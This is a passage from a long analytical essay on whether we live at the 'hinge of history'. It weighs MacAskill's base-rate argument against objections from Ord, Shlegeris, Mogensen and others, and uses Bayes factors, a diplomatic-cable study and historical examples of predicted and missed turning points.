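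The assumption applies within a world of a given size and does not imply anything about how large the world is. This differs from the Doomsday argument, in which our early place in history is evidence that there will not be many more people. MacAskill avoids that conclusion by also accepting the self-indication assumption, which gives more prior weight to worlds with more people. He points out that even if we knew the world was vast, we could ask whether we are among its most influential members.

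A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the updated odds. Raising a claim's probability from one in a hundred million (odds of 1 to 99,999,999) to 10% (odds of 1 to 9) takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which MacAskill rounds to 10 million. By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive.

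In his view, the case for a time of perils or for lock-in consists of informal arguments about future events, which are not based on data or well-understood mechanisms and which few outside critics had examined in depth. He sees no reason to give them much more weight than one good trial, let alone three million times as much. This description was fairer in 2020 than it is now, since METR and others have begun to measure AI's progress. But measuring how fast AI is improving is only one step towards showing that anybody alive is exceptionally influential.

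### Why the conclusion is "fishy"

A low prior alone is not a reason for disbelief. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal them face up, the order you see had a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but you should still believe you saw it. MacAskill contrasts this with dealing the pack in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the diamonds, and so on. A shuffle is equally unlikely to produce either order, but the perfect order has a plausible alternative explanation, which is that nobody shuffled the pack. Even if you had thought the chance of that was only one in a million, you should now be almost certain that nobody did.

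He thinks that seeming to live at the hinge of history is like seeing the perfect order. If our reasoning is poor, we could easily believe that our own time is the crucial one, since we know recent events best and campaigners want their cause to be urgent. The alternative is that our reasoning is sound and we really hold one of the rarest positions in history. In the forum post he said he would have had no such reason for suspicion if he had concluded that he lived in the 1,047th most influential century.

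*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* quantifies the point. Suppose that people at the true hinge would certainly see what looked like strong evidence of it, and that people in one ordinary century out of a hundred would see evidence that looked just as strong. The Bayes factor of such evidence is then 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. MacAskill's prior at the time that the present century is the hinge was 1 in 100,000, so the evidence raises the probability to about 1 in 1,000.

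This calculation is the most persuasive part of the argument because it limits how strongly any case can support the hypothesis. If equally convincing cases turn up in 1% of ordinary centuries, a case's Bayes factor cannot exceed 100. But the 1% is a guess, and it applies the same rate to all impressive evidence. A machine that does scientific research is stronger evidence than a prophecy that the world is about to change, because only the prophecy could appear in any century. The more specific the evidence, the fewer false alarms it should produce, and the higher its Bayes factor can be.

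### Ord's prior

Ord replied in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that the argument depends mostly on its prior. He agreed that if MacAskill's prior were correct, the evidence probably could not overcome it, but he was "quite sure" that it was the wrong one. He argued that when a range of possibilities extends indefinitely in one direction, probability should decline along it instead of staying level up to an arbitrary end point. Early centuries also have a better chance of being the most influential, because an early extinction or lock-in prevents any later one.

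He illustrated this with a standard method for events that have never happened. Suppose that every century carries the same chance of a pivotal event, but nobody knows what that chance is. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after *n* centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, and which makes the chance

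1/(2*n* + 2).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained a pivotal event, the next has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing one. Raising that chance to 10% would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 440, whereas starting from MacAskill's prior of one in a hundred million would require a Bayes factor of about 11 million.

Ord thinks we should count lives instead of centuries. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century is more like a period that follows twenty others than one that follows 2,000. The Jeffreys prior then gives a probability of about 1 in 40, and a Bayes factor of just over 4 would raise that to 10%.

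MacAskill answered that the two of them were assigning priors to different claims. Ord's claim is that a lock-in or extinction happens this century. MacAskill's is that he is one of the most influential people ever, which could be false even if lock-in happens this century, since perhaps nobody can affect it. He also listed several technical problems with Ord's method:

- It gives absurd answers about other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have a 50% chance, by Laplace's rule, of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow.
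- The probabilities need not add up. If there will be exactly three people, their chances of being the most influential sum to ½ + ½ × ⅓ + ½ × ⅔ × ¼, which is ¾, although one of them must be.
- The answer depends on when the count begins. With the Jeffreys prior, starting 10,000 years ago gives about 1 in 200, while starting with the first mammals, some 200 million years ago, gives about 1 in 4 million.
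- Someone could apply the method separately to a lock-in of utilitarian values, of Kantian values and of fascist values. Each would get the same probability as lock-in in general, and with enough of them some lock-in this century would look almost certain.

MacAskill added in the chapter that the method would have predicted that the most influential people very probably lived in the past. Ord had largely conceded this. Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without the event. Ord said this reflected poorly on the prior but did not quite rule it out.

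He had answers to some of the other problems. The method is meant for cases where the population size is unknown or an early event prevents later ones, and neither is true of strength. Counting lives makes the starting date less important, because few people lived in the earliest periods. And one can avoid the multiplying lock-ins by first estimating how long each kind of event would take to reach a 50% chance of having happened, then using the method only to adjust for the time that has passed.

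Ord also suggested that someone unsure which prior to use could mix them. Giving his prior of 1 in 40 a weight of 10% makes the combined chance at least 1 in 400, however small the other prior is. MacAskill replied that the long absence of pivotal events is itself evidence about which prior is right, and Ord accepted that this might reduce or remove the effect. Under Ord's prior, there was only about a 13% chance that twenty periods would pass without the event, whereas a prior on which such events are extremely rare made this almost certain. If we assign the 10% weight before those twenty periods instead of after them, it falls to about 1.4% by the end, and the combined chance falls from 1 in 400 to roughly 1 in 3,000.

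So the 1 in 40 figure is fragile. Ord's more modest claim, that the prior should decline over time, is much harder to reject, and MacAskill said he was sympathetic to it. Another commenter averaged over many simple patterns that influence might follow through history and got about a 2% chance that the most influential moment falls in the next ten centuries, or 1 in 500 per century if divided equally.

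### Shlegeris on being early

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is surprising that we live so early in history, and that our influence adds little to the surprise. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. Anyone who expects such a future and trusts the historical record already accepts that coincidence. The chance of living in one particular century of ten billion people is only ten times smaller.

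On this view, since we appear to be early, we should ask how likely early people are to have exceptional influence. There are ordinary reasons to think they might. A small population in one place is easier to destroy than a civilisation spread across regions that can no longer reach each other. People may also invent the means of destroying themselves before they invent reliable protection, in which case the dangerous period comes early in any long history. These reasons could be wrong, but we don't need a Bayes factor in the trillions to take them seriously.

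MacAskill conceded much of this. He told Ord that his choice of prior would be "washed out" by models in which features such as our earliness and small population are important. He preferred to treat these features as evidence rather than build them into the prior, but did not think the difference mattered much. A footnote in his post gives a final probability of between 0.1% and 1% that this is the most influential century, though he calls the range made-up and unstable. Reaching that range from a prior of 1 in 100,000 requires a Bayes factor of between 100 and about 1,000. So even in 2019, he was giving general facts about our position at least the weight that statisticians call decisive.

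People can affect the future but not the past, so earlier people have more lives ahead of them to influence. But MacAskill points out that the very first person has only twice as many people ahead of her as the person in the middle. Being early can make someone billions of times more influential only if the course of history becomes much harder to change later.

Shlegeris also observes that the base-rate argument counts against patient philanthropy, the practice of investing resources to do more good with them later. If money can compound for centuries, people who can start saving now are extraordinarily well placed compared with nearly everyone who comes after them. Someone who rejects the hinge hypothesis because it makes us too special should be just as suspicious of that conclusion.

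### Mogensen on averages

Mogensen objects to the prior for a different reason. His version of the hypothesis requires only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical. Let *N* be the number of present and future people, in millions. For each possible *N*, the self-sampling assumption gives a chance of 1/*N* of being among the million most influential of them, so the correct prior is the expected value of 1/*N*. This can be very different from 1 divided by the expected value of *N*.

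Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive when he wrote are the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion will follow. The expected value of *N* is about 10¹⁸, and dividing 1 by it gives roughly MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion. The average of 1/*N* is

0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 1/10¹⁸,

which is about 1 in 77,000. The correct figure is larger by thirteen orders of magnitude, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of extinction.

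William Kiely had made a similar point in the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, in which MacAskill had calculated a prior by dividing 1 by an expected number of centuries. In one of Kiely's examples, there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that civilisation lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The correct prior is just over 10%, because if this century is the last, it is automatically the most influential one remaining. MacAskill's method would instead give a prior of about 1 in 900, since the expected number of centuries is about 900.

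MacAskill admitted the mistake. He replied that influence matters far more in a world with a vast future, so he would restrict the question to such worlds. His chapter does this by including a vast population in the hypothesis. Within those worlds, the prior is tiny again. Kiely objected that the restriction leaves out people who could have prevented an early extinction but failed. Their world has a small population only because they failed, and they could not have known beforehand which kind of world theirs would be.

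Mogensen and Kiely are right about the arithmetic. But the 1 in 77,000 does not show that anyone has great influence, since someone could be among the most influential million of the last 7.7 billion people without having much. If nobody could have prevented the extinction, even the most influential person of the final century could not have saved the future. Kiely's objection is stronger, because a prior that considers only long futures assumes that humanity survives, and many who believe we live at a pivotal time think people now have to secure that survival.

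MacAskill might try to strengthen his argument by also counting people who lived in the past. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that comparing ourselves with the dead is irrelevant to whether we should spend or save. MacAskill also already believes that people today are more influential than anyone before them, which this prior would make very improbable.

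### How much depends on the wording

Claims about a century and claims about a person can sound alike and have very different probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of the million most influential people live in one particular century, which has a population of ten billion. A random member of that century then has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of them:

0.1 × 1,000,000/10,000,000,000 = 0.00001.

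Two people might agree about everything even if one says this century has a 10% chance of being the hinge and the other says you have a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the most influential people ever.

The evidence required differs just as much. If there will be a hundred trillion people, and the million most influential all live in the same century of ten billion, the prior that it is our century is 1 in 10,000. Raising that to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 1,100. Reaching 10% for the claim that you are one of the million takes a factor of about 11 million. Most of the extra evidence needed is about who within the century has influence, and people can often find that out quite easily. Someone who advises a government on AI does not need extraordinary evidence to conclude that she has more say over AI than a random person.

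Shortening the period also raises the prior probability. MacAskill says that even on his restricted version, which covers only the next thousand years, it is improbable in advance that we are the ones who can do the most good. But *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* gives a simple estimate that makes this much less improbable. If the best time to spend is some 20-year period in the next 1,000 years, the chance that we are in it is 1 in 50. This justifies some scepticism, but evidence with a Bayes factor of 5 or 6 would raise the chance to about 10%.

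It would be simpler to say that we live at an enormously influential time and leave open whether it is the most influential. MacAskill objects that this does not help defend the view of superintelligence he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because if we find it incredible that our time is the decisive one, we have to reject that view or think superintelligence is far away. He also notes in the forum post that being in one of the ten most influential times is only ten times as likely in advance as being in the single most influential one. Both points are correct, but most of the milder claims people make are not about rank. Someone can think that a 5% cut in the risk of an AI takeover would be very valuable without having any opinion on whether a better opportunity will arise tens of thousands of years from now.

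### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but argues that a forecast of transformative AI within a few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. His work on growth suggests one reason. If this is one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be, and the decisive century is equally likely to be any of them, the prior that it is this one is 1 in 80. Evidence with a Bayes factor of about 9 would then raise the probability to 10%. If we think there is only a 10% chance that the decisive century is among those 80, the prior falls to 1 in 800 and the required Bayes factor rises to about 90.

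This answers someone who treats the present as an ordinary century out of ten million, because we can tell that it is unusual without any view about AI. But the claim that transformative AI will arrive this century is much weaker than the claim that this century is the most important. Suppose AI causes a change as large as the industrial revolution, and ten more changes of that size follow before civilisation settles into a stable form. If each of the eleven is equally likely to be the decisive one, this century has only a 1 in 11 chance of being the most important, even if transformative AI is certain to arrive. Karnofsky's low burden of proof therefore applies to the forecast about technology. The claim about importance also needs an argument that later changes will matter less, and the main candidate is lock-in.

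### Whether our position is real

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* separately argues that if our position looks too special to be true, we may be in a computer simulation. Historians today study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. Our descendants might likewise be especially interested in the most influential time in history, and with enough computing power they could simulate it in detail many times, including the minds of the people in it. Most people who seemed to be living at that time would then be simulated. MacAskill concludes that apparent evidence that we live at the most influential time should not greatly raise our confidence that we both live at that time and are not in a simulation.

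That combination matters because work on existential risk is worth much less inside a simulation. The simulated future is probably short, since whoever runs the program can stop it. Extending it might also add nothing overall, if they would otherwise run another simulation on the same computer. MacAskill was reluctant to put much weight on any of this. He thought it more likely that some of the arguments for the hinge were weak, and he left simulations out of his later chapter.

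A commenter on the post was more willing to follow the argument. He gave prior probabilities of 10% to our being in a simulation, 1% to there being convincing but mistaken arguments for the hinge, and 0.1% to our really being at the hinge. If all three would make us seem to be at the hinge, and nothing else would, then the fact that we seem to be there multiplies each probability by about 9. The probability of a simulation rises to 90%, and that of the hinge to only 0.9%. The result depends almost entirely on the prior for a simulation. If that were 0.1%, mistaken arguments would be the most likely explanation, at 83%, and the probability of the hinge would be about 8%.

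Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper on lock-in, replied that we may have reason to act as if we were at the real hinge even if we are probably simulated. Suppose the people at the hinge influence 10⁶⁰ future lives, and their descendants simulate them 10⁵⁰ times. People in some less important period influence 10⁵⁵ lives and appear in 10⁴² simulations. The real people and their copies think alike, so they tend to make the same choices. Nearly all the good from such a choice comes through the real people, and that good is far greater at the hinge. Shulman allowed that the conclusion might change if simulated lives made up most of the value in history.

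MacAskill agreed that we should perhaps act in the same way, but suggested an exception. The most momentous time might be simulated 1,000 times as often as the twentieth most momentous without being 1,000 times as influential. In that case, we should give more weight in our decisions to the possibility that we live at the twentieth than we otherwise would. Another commenter answered that this follows only if each person considers just the effects of their own act. If we choose one policy for the real person and all the copies together, the extra copies make no difference. The simulation argument therefore depends on unsettled questions in decision theory as well as on guesses about how our descendants will use their computers. It gives little practical reason to neglect the long-run future.

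### What survives

Each row of the table shows the Bayes factor needed to raise one version of the claim to a probability of 10%. The last column shows that version's probability after a Bayes factor of 100, the limit in MacAskill's calculation about false alarms.

| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed for 10% | Probability after a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are among the top million of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 1 in a million |
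| This is the most influential century (prior in the 2019 post) | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 0.1% |
| A pivotal event happens this century (Ord, counting centuries) | 1 in 4,000 | 440 | 2.4% |
| This is the decisive one of 80 fast-growing centuries | 1 in 80 | 9 | 56% |
| We are in the best 20 years of the next 1,000 for spending | 1 in 50 | 5 | 67% |
| A pivotal event happens this century (Ord, counting lives) | 1 in 40 | 4 | 72% |

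The base-rate argument succeeds against the claim in the first row, at least for someone with no special evidence about her own position. Nobody has produced evidence with a Bayes factor of 11 million, and it is hard to imagine what such evidence would look like. But few people need that claim to decide what to do. For the claims about centuries and decades, the priors differ by a factor of 2,500, and nobody has found a neutral way to choose between them. MacAskill cannot treat the hypothesis as refuted before looking at the evidence, and Ord cannot establish it with figures that depend so much on how he counts.

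The point about false alarms holds whichever prior we choose. Before trusting an argument that our time is the crucial one, we need to know how often people in ordinary times have had arguments that seemed just as good. If we start with a prior of 1 in 4,000 and such arguments turn up in 1 in 100 ordinary centuries, the probability that ours is the crucial one rises to only about 2%. If they turn up in 1 in 1,000, it rises to 20%.

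## Whether people can recognise a turning point while living through it

MacAskill's calculation about false alarms relies on a guess about how often people in ordinary centuries could make a convincing case that their own century was important. Nobody has measured this, but in *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and three colleagues studied a similar question on a much smaller scale. They tested whether the messages that American diplomats treated as important were the ones that historians later valued.

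### Two million diplomatic cables

The researchers used 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies sent each other between 1973 and 1979. Most dealt with routine business such as officials' travel plans. Decades later, the department's historians put 1,723 of them (0.09%) into *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary record of American diplomacy. To estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time, the researchers gave it a score that combined 22 markers, including its secrecy, its urgency and whether the sender wanted the president or secretary of state to see it.

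The score did contain information, since eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned the biggest events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. The researchers measured its accuracy with F1, which is 1 when a method finds every historic cable with no false alarms, and close to 0 when it misses nearly all of them or nearly all of its picks are wrong. With equal numbers of historic and ordinary cables, F1 was 0.86. It fell to 0.33 with 50 ordinary cables for each historic one, and to 0.05 with the full collection.

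They also wanted to know whether a better-informed observer would have done better. They trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973–1978, including their text, and on which of those cables the historians had chosen. Then they tested both methods on the cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168.

| Method | Cables flagged as historic | Correct | Historic cables missed |
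|---|---|---|---|
| Importance at the time | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 141 |

Only three of the correct picks were the same. The model may have done better than the table suggests, because 83 of its 173 false alarms were about the same subjects as its correct picks, and the historians may have chosen a different cable about the same negotiations. Its misses are harder to excuse. One of the lowest-scoring historic cables was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and filed as administrative, but scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights.

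The diplomats' markers flagged 10% of the historic cables and 0.23% of the others, so a flag multiplied the odds that a cable was historic by about 43 (the Bayes factor). The model's flags multiplied them by about 300. Both are strong evidence, but most flags were still wrong because only about one cable in 1,900 was historic. If half of the cables had been historic, the diplomats' flags would have been right 98% of the time. The F1 score therefore falls in larger samples because historic cables are rarer there, not because the diplomats' judgement is worse. The study shows why priors matter so much, but we can't use it to choose a prior for a century.

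It is weaker evidence about whole eras for other reasons. The diplomats were not trying to predict what historians would think, and a message can be secret and urgent for a week without mattering afterwards. Historians also choose documents because they help explain a period, not because they affected the very long run. Someone assessing a century has far fewer candidates to compare, at least among past centuries, and can use measurements such as the growth record. But they have to look much further ahead than thirty years, and they have nothing like the model's training data, because nobody has a list of past centuries labelled by how much they affected the far future.

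### Danto's ideal chronicler

The study tested an argument by the philosopher Arthur Danto. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), he imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened so far and can analyse it without limit. Danto argued that even this chronicler could not tell which present events future historians would consider significant, because their judgements will depend on events that have not happened yet.

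Some true descriptions of an event can be given only later. A chronicler in 1618 could record a revolt in Bohemia, but not that the Thirty Years' War had begun. Someone watching the storming of the Bastille on 14 July 1789 could see a crowd capture a fortress, but could not know how it would change ideas about who had the right to rule. In Cosmos' *Historical significance is extremely difficult to predict*, Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the cable study, says that the storming's full significance emerged only months or even years later. Still, Risi and Sharma point out that within days people saw it as a legitimate popular revolt. They also note that people called the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall historic immediately and still do.

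Danto's argument applies fully to the claim that our time is pivotal. If a regime takes permanent control this century, nobody can observe now that its control is permanent, because that depends on what happens in later centuries. The argument is much weaker against the claim that our time is influential, because MacAskill defines influence in terms of *expected* good, and people can estimate probabilities in advance. A patient about to have a dangerous operation knows that the next few hours matter more than most, without knowing how the operation will turn out.

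### False alarms

MacAskill's historical example of a false alarm comes from the third century BCE, when Li Si, an adviser to the state of Qin, urged his king to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si warned that if the king let it pass, the other states would form an alliance, and no later ruler, however virtuous, would be able to annex them. MacAskill presents this as a case of salience, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is most vivid, usually the events around us.

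Li Si was right that Qin had an extraordinary opportunity. Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BCE, and China had emperors, with interruptions, until 1912. He was probably wrong that the opportunity would never return, since the Qin dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years and later rulers reunified China several times. Someone can be right that their time is very important but wrong to call it a unique chance. Li Si was also trying to persuade a king to go to war, which gave him a reason to exaggerate.

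Predictions of the end of the world are easier to check when they include dates. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and the radio evangelist Harold Camping announced that the Last Judgement would begin on 21 May 2011. These failures are weak evidence against arguments that don't rely on scripture. A more worrying precedent is *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He had data, a plausible mechanism and scientific training. Famines occurred in that decade, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, partly because farmers were adopting more productive crops.

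### Missed turning points

The classical economists made the opposite mistake. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's first commercial steam engines began work. Smith knew Watt from Glasgow and understood how specialisation and machinery raise output. But he expected that a country would eventually become as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would be low. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would keep pressing against the food supply. In 1817 David Ricardo argued that feeding more people would mean farming worse land, and that the rising cost of food would reduce profits until growth stopped.

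None of the three economists foresaw sustained growth in income per person. Over the nineteenth century, Britain's population more than tripled and its people became much richer. The economists were observant, lived in the country where the change was happening, and had theories that fit nearly all of earlier history. They went wrong by expecting the long-run pattern to continue, as someone taking the outside view would have.

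### The physicists of 1939 to 1945

Some nuclear physicists came closer to recognising a turning point in advance. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, the same year that Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, Szilard and others quickly saw that a bomb might be possible. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt of this possibility. In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck predicted that using one on Japan without warning would make an arms race more likely.

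The physicists had better evidence than Li Si or Miller. They knew roughly how much energy each splitting atom released, and could measure whether it released enough neutrons to split others. Laboratories in several countries confirmed the splitting of uranium within weeks. So the physicists had only a few steps to get right, and a sceptic could check the most surprising one. They did less well at predicting how the bomb would affect world politics, which was harder. Many of them joined the project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany never came close.

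Recognising the turning point also gave the physicists some influence over it, but not control. Einstein's letter helped to start government research, but the government rejected the Franck committee's advice and bombed two cities in August 1945. Today's AI researchers have some of the physicists' advantages, since they can measure how quickly AI is improving, but they have no calculation for lock-in like the one physicists had for the energy released by fission.

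These cases are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often people are right about their own time. Dramatic predictions are also more likely to be recorded and preserved than the far more common belief that little is about to change.

### Whether history only seems to speed up

Many people think that our time is special because great events seem to come faster and faster. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a version of this pattern in which the intervals between major developments halve as they approach 2040. Modern humans spread out from Africa 512 lifetimes of 80 years before that date, agriculture began 128 lifetimes before it, writing 64, and the industrial revolution about 4. If the pattern continued, infinitely many revolutions would occur before 2040.

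He then gave a good reason to doubt it. A historian in 1525 could have noticed that Europeans began printing books in about 1444, reached America 48 years later and began the Reformation about 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, so if the pattern continued, the next would be 12 years, then 6, and the gaps would shrink to nothing by 1540. Other events that the historian thought important, but that most people have now forgotten, would have strengthened the pattern.

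Schmidhuber suggests that people and societies may give equal space in memory to stretches of the past that get longer the further back they go. Suppose that something equally important happens every ten years, and history books include one event from 10 to 20 years ago, one from 20 to 40, one from 40 to 80, and so on. The remembered events will get closer together towards the present even though the pace never changes, so readers in any century will think history is speeding up towards a climax in their own time. He thinks this may be why there have always been prophets announcing that the end is near. He also admits that he is biased, because he was born in 1963 and would like to live to see the climax.

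In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2025), who also studies historical milestones, reduces 128 proposed milestones to 14, from the control of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023. He accepts that memory explains part of the pattern. When someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list beside the internet, he doubted that people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. But he argues that people do not forget the very greatest milestones. His forecasts also depend mainly on the six most recent, from the Renaissance onwards, and he thinks that period is too short for anything so important to have been forgotten. He adds that people recognised most milestones at once, and nuclear energy well before it arrived.

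This is a fair answer to the worry about forgetting, but not to the worry about overrating recent events. People in 2500 may well remember the printing press, but that doesn't mean they will rank the AI of 2023 beside it, as Modis does. His claim that people recognised most milestones at once has a similar weakness, because our own opinion is the only evidence that the latest ones are milestones at all. Lists like these also support very different forecasts. Schmidhuber's intervals between milestones shrink to nothing by about 2040, whereas Modis concludes that the pace is peaking now, the next comparable milestone will come in about 2050, and later ones will be further apart.

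The fact that great events seem to cluster in our own time is poor evidence that it is the crucial one. The record of economic growth since 1820 is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on which events people remember.

### Biases in both directions

MacAskill gives confirmation bias as another reason to distrust ourselves. He and Parfit both wanted the world to do much more to prevent extinction. People with that aim benefit if others believe the risk is high, even if it is low, and may overstate it without noticing. They also tend to collect arguments for a conclusion they have already reached instead of testing it. Self-importance favours the same conclusion, since it is flattering to think that one's own work could decide the future. Recruitment does too, because an organisation can attract capable people more easily if it can say that this is the decisive decade.

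Other biases make people expect too little change. Normality bias is the tendency to assume that things will go on much as they are. People also look more foolish for announcing a turning point that never comes than for missing a real one, because many others will have missed it too.

The 2022 tournament that supplied Clancy's estimates of pandemic risk provides some evidence that forecasters have expected too little from AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its questions had been settled, and the superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters most of all.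 Language models scored much higher than forecasters had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

This shows that people with a good general record of forecasting can still underestimate a fast-moving technology. It does not prove that normality bias was the cause, and predicting a test score is very different from recognising a turning point in history.

Experts can also misjudge importance within their own field. In his survey *2006*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) warned that recent events are the hardest to judge. He then suggested that the most important recent development was AI's transition into a formal science with mathematical proofs of optimality. Since then, neural networks trained on huge amounts of data have changed the field most. Schmidhuber ranked the proofs above neural networks even though he had done pioneering work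 on neural networks himself.

A person cannot assume that these biases cancel out, because their strength depends on who is judging. Someone whose friends and employer all believe in a coming intelligence explosion risks little socially by agreeing, and has more reason to worry about confirmation bias. Normality bias is the greater danger in a profession where people tend to ridicule the subject.

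### Who is left at the end of a long argument

People who accept that our time is pivotal often say that critics have not engaged with the arguments. Trammell, the economist whose model MacAskill used, explains why this can be true without proving much. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* quotes him describing people who hear the arguments for an unusual claim one round at a time. How convincing each round seems depends partly on its strength and partly on chance. Those who find a round unconvincing leave, so only the others hear the next.

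Suppose 1,000 people start hearing a six-step argument, and at each step 80% of those listening accept it and the rest leave. About 328 people reach the sixth step and 262 accept it. Believers can then truthfully say that the argument persuaded 80% of those who heard all of it, although it failed to persuade 74% of those who started. They can also say that most people reject each sceptic's particular objection, because only a minority objects to each step. Even if everyone heard all six steps, most would still reject the conclusion.

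This applies to the case for a pivotal present, which depends on AI automating research, progress accelerating, the results becoming permanent and somebody alive now being able to change them. But the same filter would operate even if the conclusion were true, because people also give up on correct arguments when they are busy or the argument is difficult. In early 1939, the people who took an atomic bomb seriously were also a small group with an alarming theory. Trammell's point is a reason to ignore how many well-informed people agree, but not a reason to think they are wrong.

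One way to avoid the filter is to recruit people before they have heard the arguments and pay them to stay. The tournament came close to this by rewarding participants for forecasting accurately and for persuading each other. The experts and superforecasters still ended up far apart on extinction risk, so losing sceptics along the way cannot fully explain such disagreements. Yet the superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group, also underestimated AI the most.

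The other way is to replace steps that people judge by how plausible they sound with steps that anyone can check, as the physicists did. METR's work at Anthropic begins to do this for the claim that AI speeds up AI research, although outsiders cannot yet check most of it. Nobody has found a comparable test for the claims that the results would last for millions of years or that a particular person could improve them.

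## Whether later generations could do more good

People who doubt that they can improve the far future themselves may still be able to help someone who can, by passing their resources to later generations, who will probably know more. MacAskill's second argument against the hinge of history hypothesis rests on this possibility. The argument does not start from a prior, so it would count against the hypothesis even for someone who accepts Ord's prior.

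The argument is inductive, projecting a past pattern into the future. Comparable people have become more influential over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both should keep growing, so the people we can pass resources to will probably be more influential than we are.

### The record since 1600

MacAskill begins with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, that piles of straw produced mice and that werewolves lived in Belgium. Most of the threats to humanity's survival at the time were natural, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and nobody knew about them or could have done anything about them. People also regarded slavery as part of the natural order and celebrated torture. If this person had a fortune, leaving it to us would probably have done more good than spending it.

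The comparison with 1920 or 1970 is closer, because by then people could foresee some dangers from new technology. By 1970, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had already written about possible risks from AI. But people could do little about these dangers, and much of the relevant science was missing. Researchers did not develop the idea of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun, until the 1980s. Population ethics, which asks how to value the creation of new people, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill finds it hard to believe that anyone would have reliably put preventing extinction ahead of other causes without this field.

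He also considers donors who want only to help people of their own time. The world has become much richer, which might have worsened their opportunities. But donors can now buy the poorest people cheap life-saving medicine that did not exist in the 1920s, and researchers have learned much more since the 1970s about which kinds of aid work.

We also know of questions we haven't yet answered. MacAskill's examples include how likely civilisation would be to recover from a disaster that killed most people, how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. An answer to any of these could change what a careful donor should fund.

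### Whether influence has really been rising

Mogensen objects that this evidence mostly compares the past with the present. It suggests that we have more influence than people had in 1600 or 1920, but offers little evidence on whether people in 1600 had more than people in 1300. A single recent jump in influence would fit the evidence as well as a long upward trend, and would give much less reason to expect further increases. Such a jump would also make us unusually influential, which MacAskill's own prior counts against.

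Influence may also have peaked at particular times. The physicists who foresaw the atomic bomb had opportunities in 1939 that few scientists had in 1970, and if MacAskill's later suggestion about the American founders is right, 1787 was another peak. General knowledge can rise steadily while the best opportunities come and go. The comparison with 1600 is still convincing, but we can't infer from it whether people in the next century will have more or less influence than people in this one.

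Mogensen bases his other criticism on the ambiguity he found in the definition. If spending and investing have always done equal amounts of good, and both amounts have risen, the trend gives us no reason to save.

If a pound will do more good next century than it does now, and it survives until then, saving it must be better than spending it. Saving and spending can stay equally good while opportunities improve only if savings lose value at exactly the rate that offsets the improvement, for instance because governments seize them or trustees misuse them. A fortune left in 1600 for wise people to use in 2026 would probably not have reached them. Improving opportunities therefore favour saving, provided that the resources reach the people they are meant for.

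### Whether it will keep rising

The second premise treats knowledge and opportunities together, although knowledge can grow while opportunities shrink. People rarely lose scientific knowledge, but they do use up opportunities such as eradicating smallpox, which can't be done again. MacAskill also concedes that our understanding of the world must eventually improve more slowly, and that this progress may have been slowing for fifty years.

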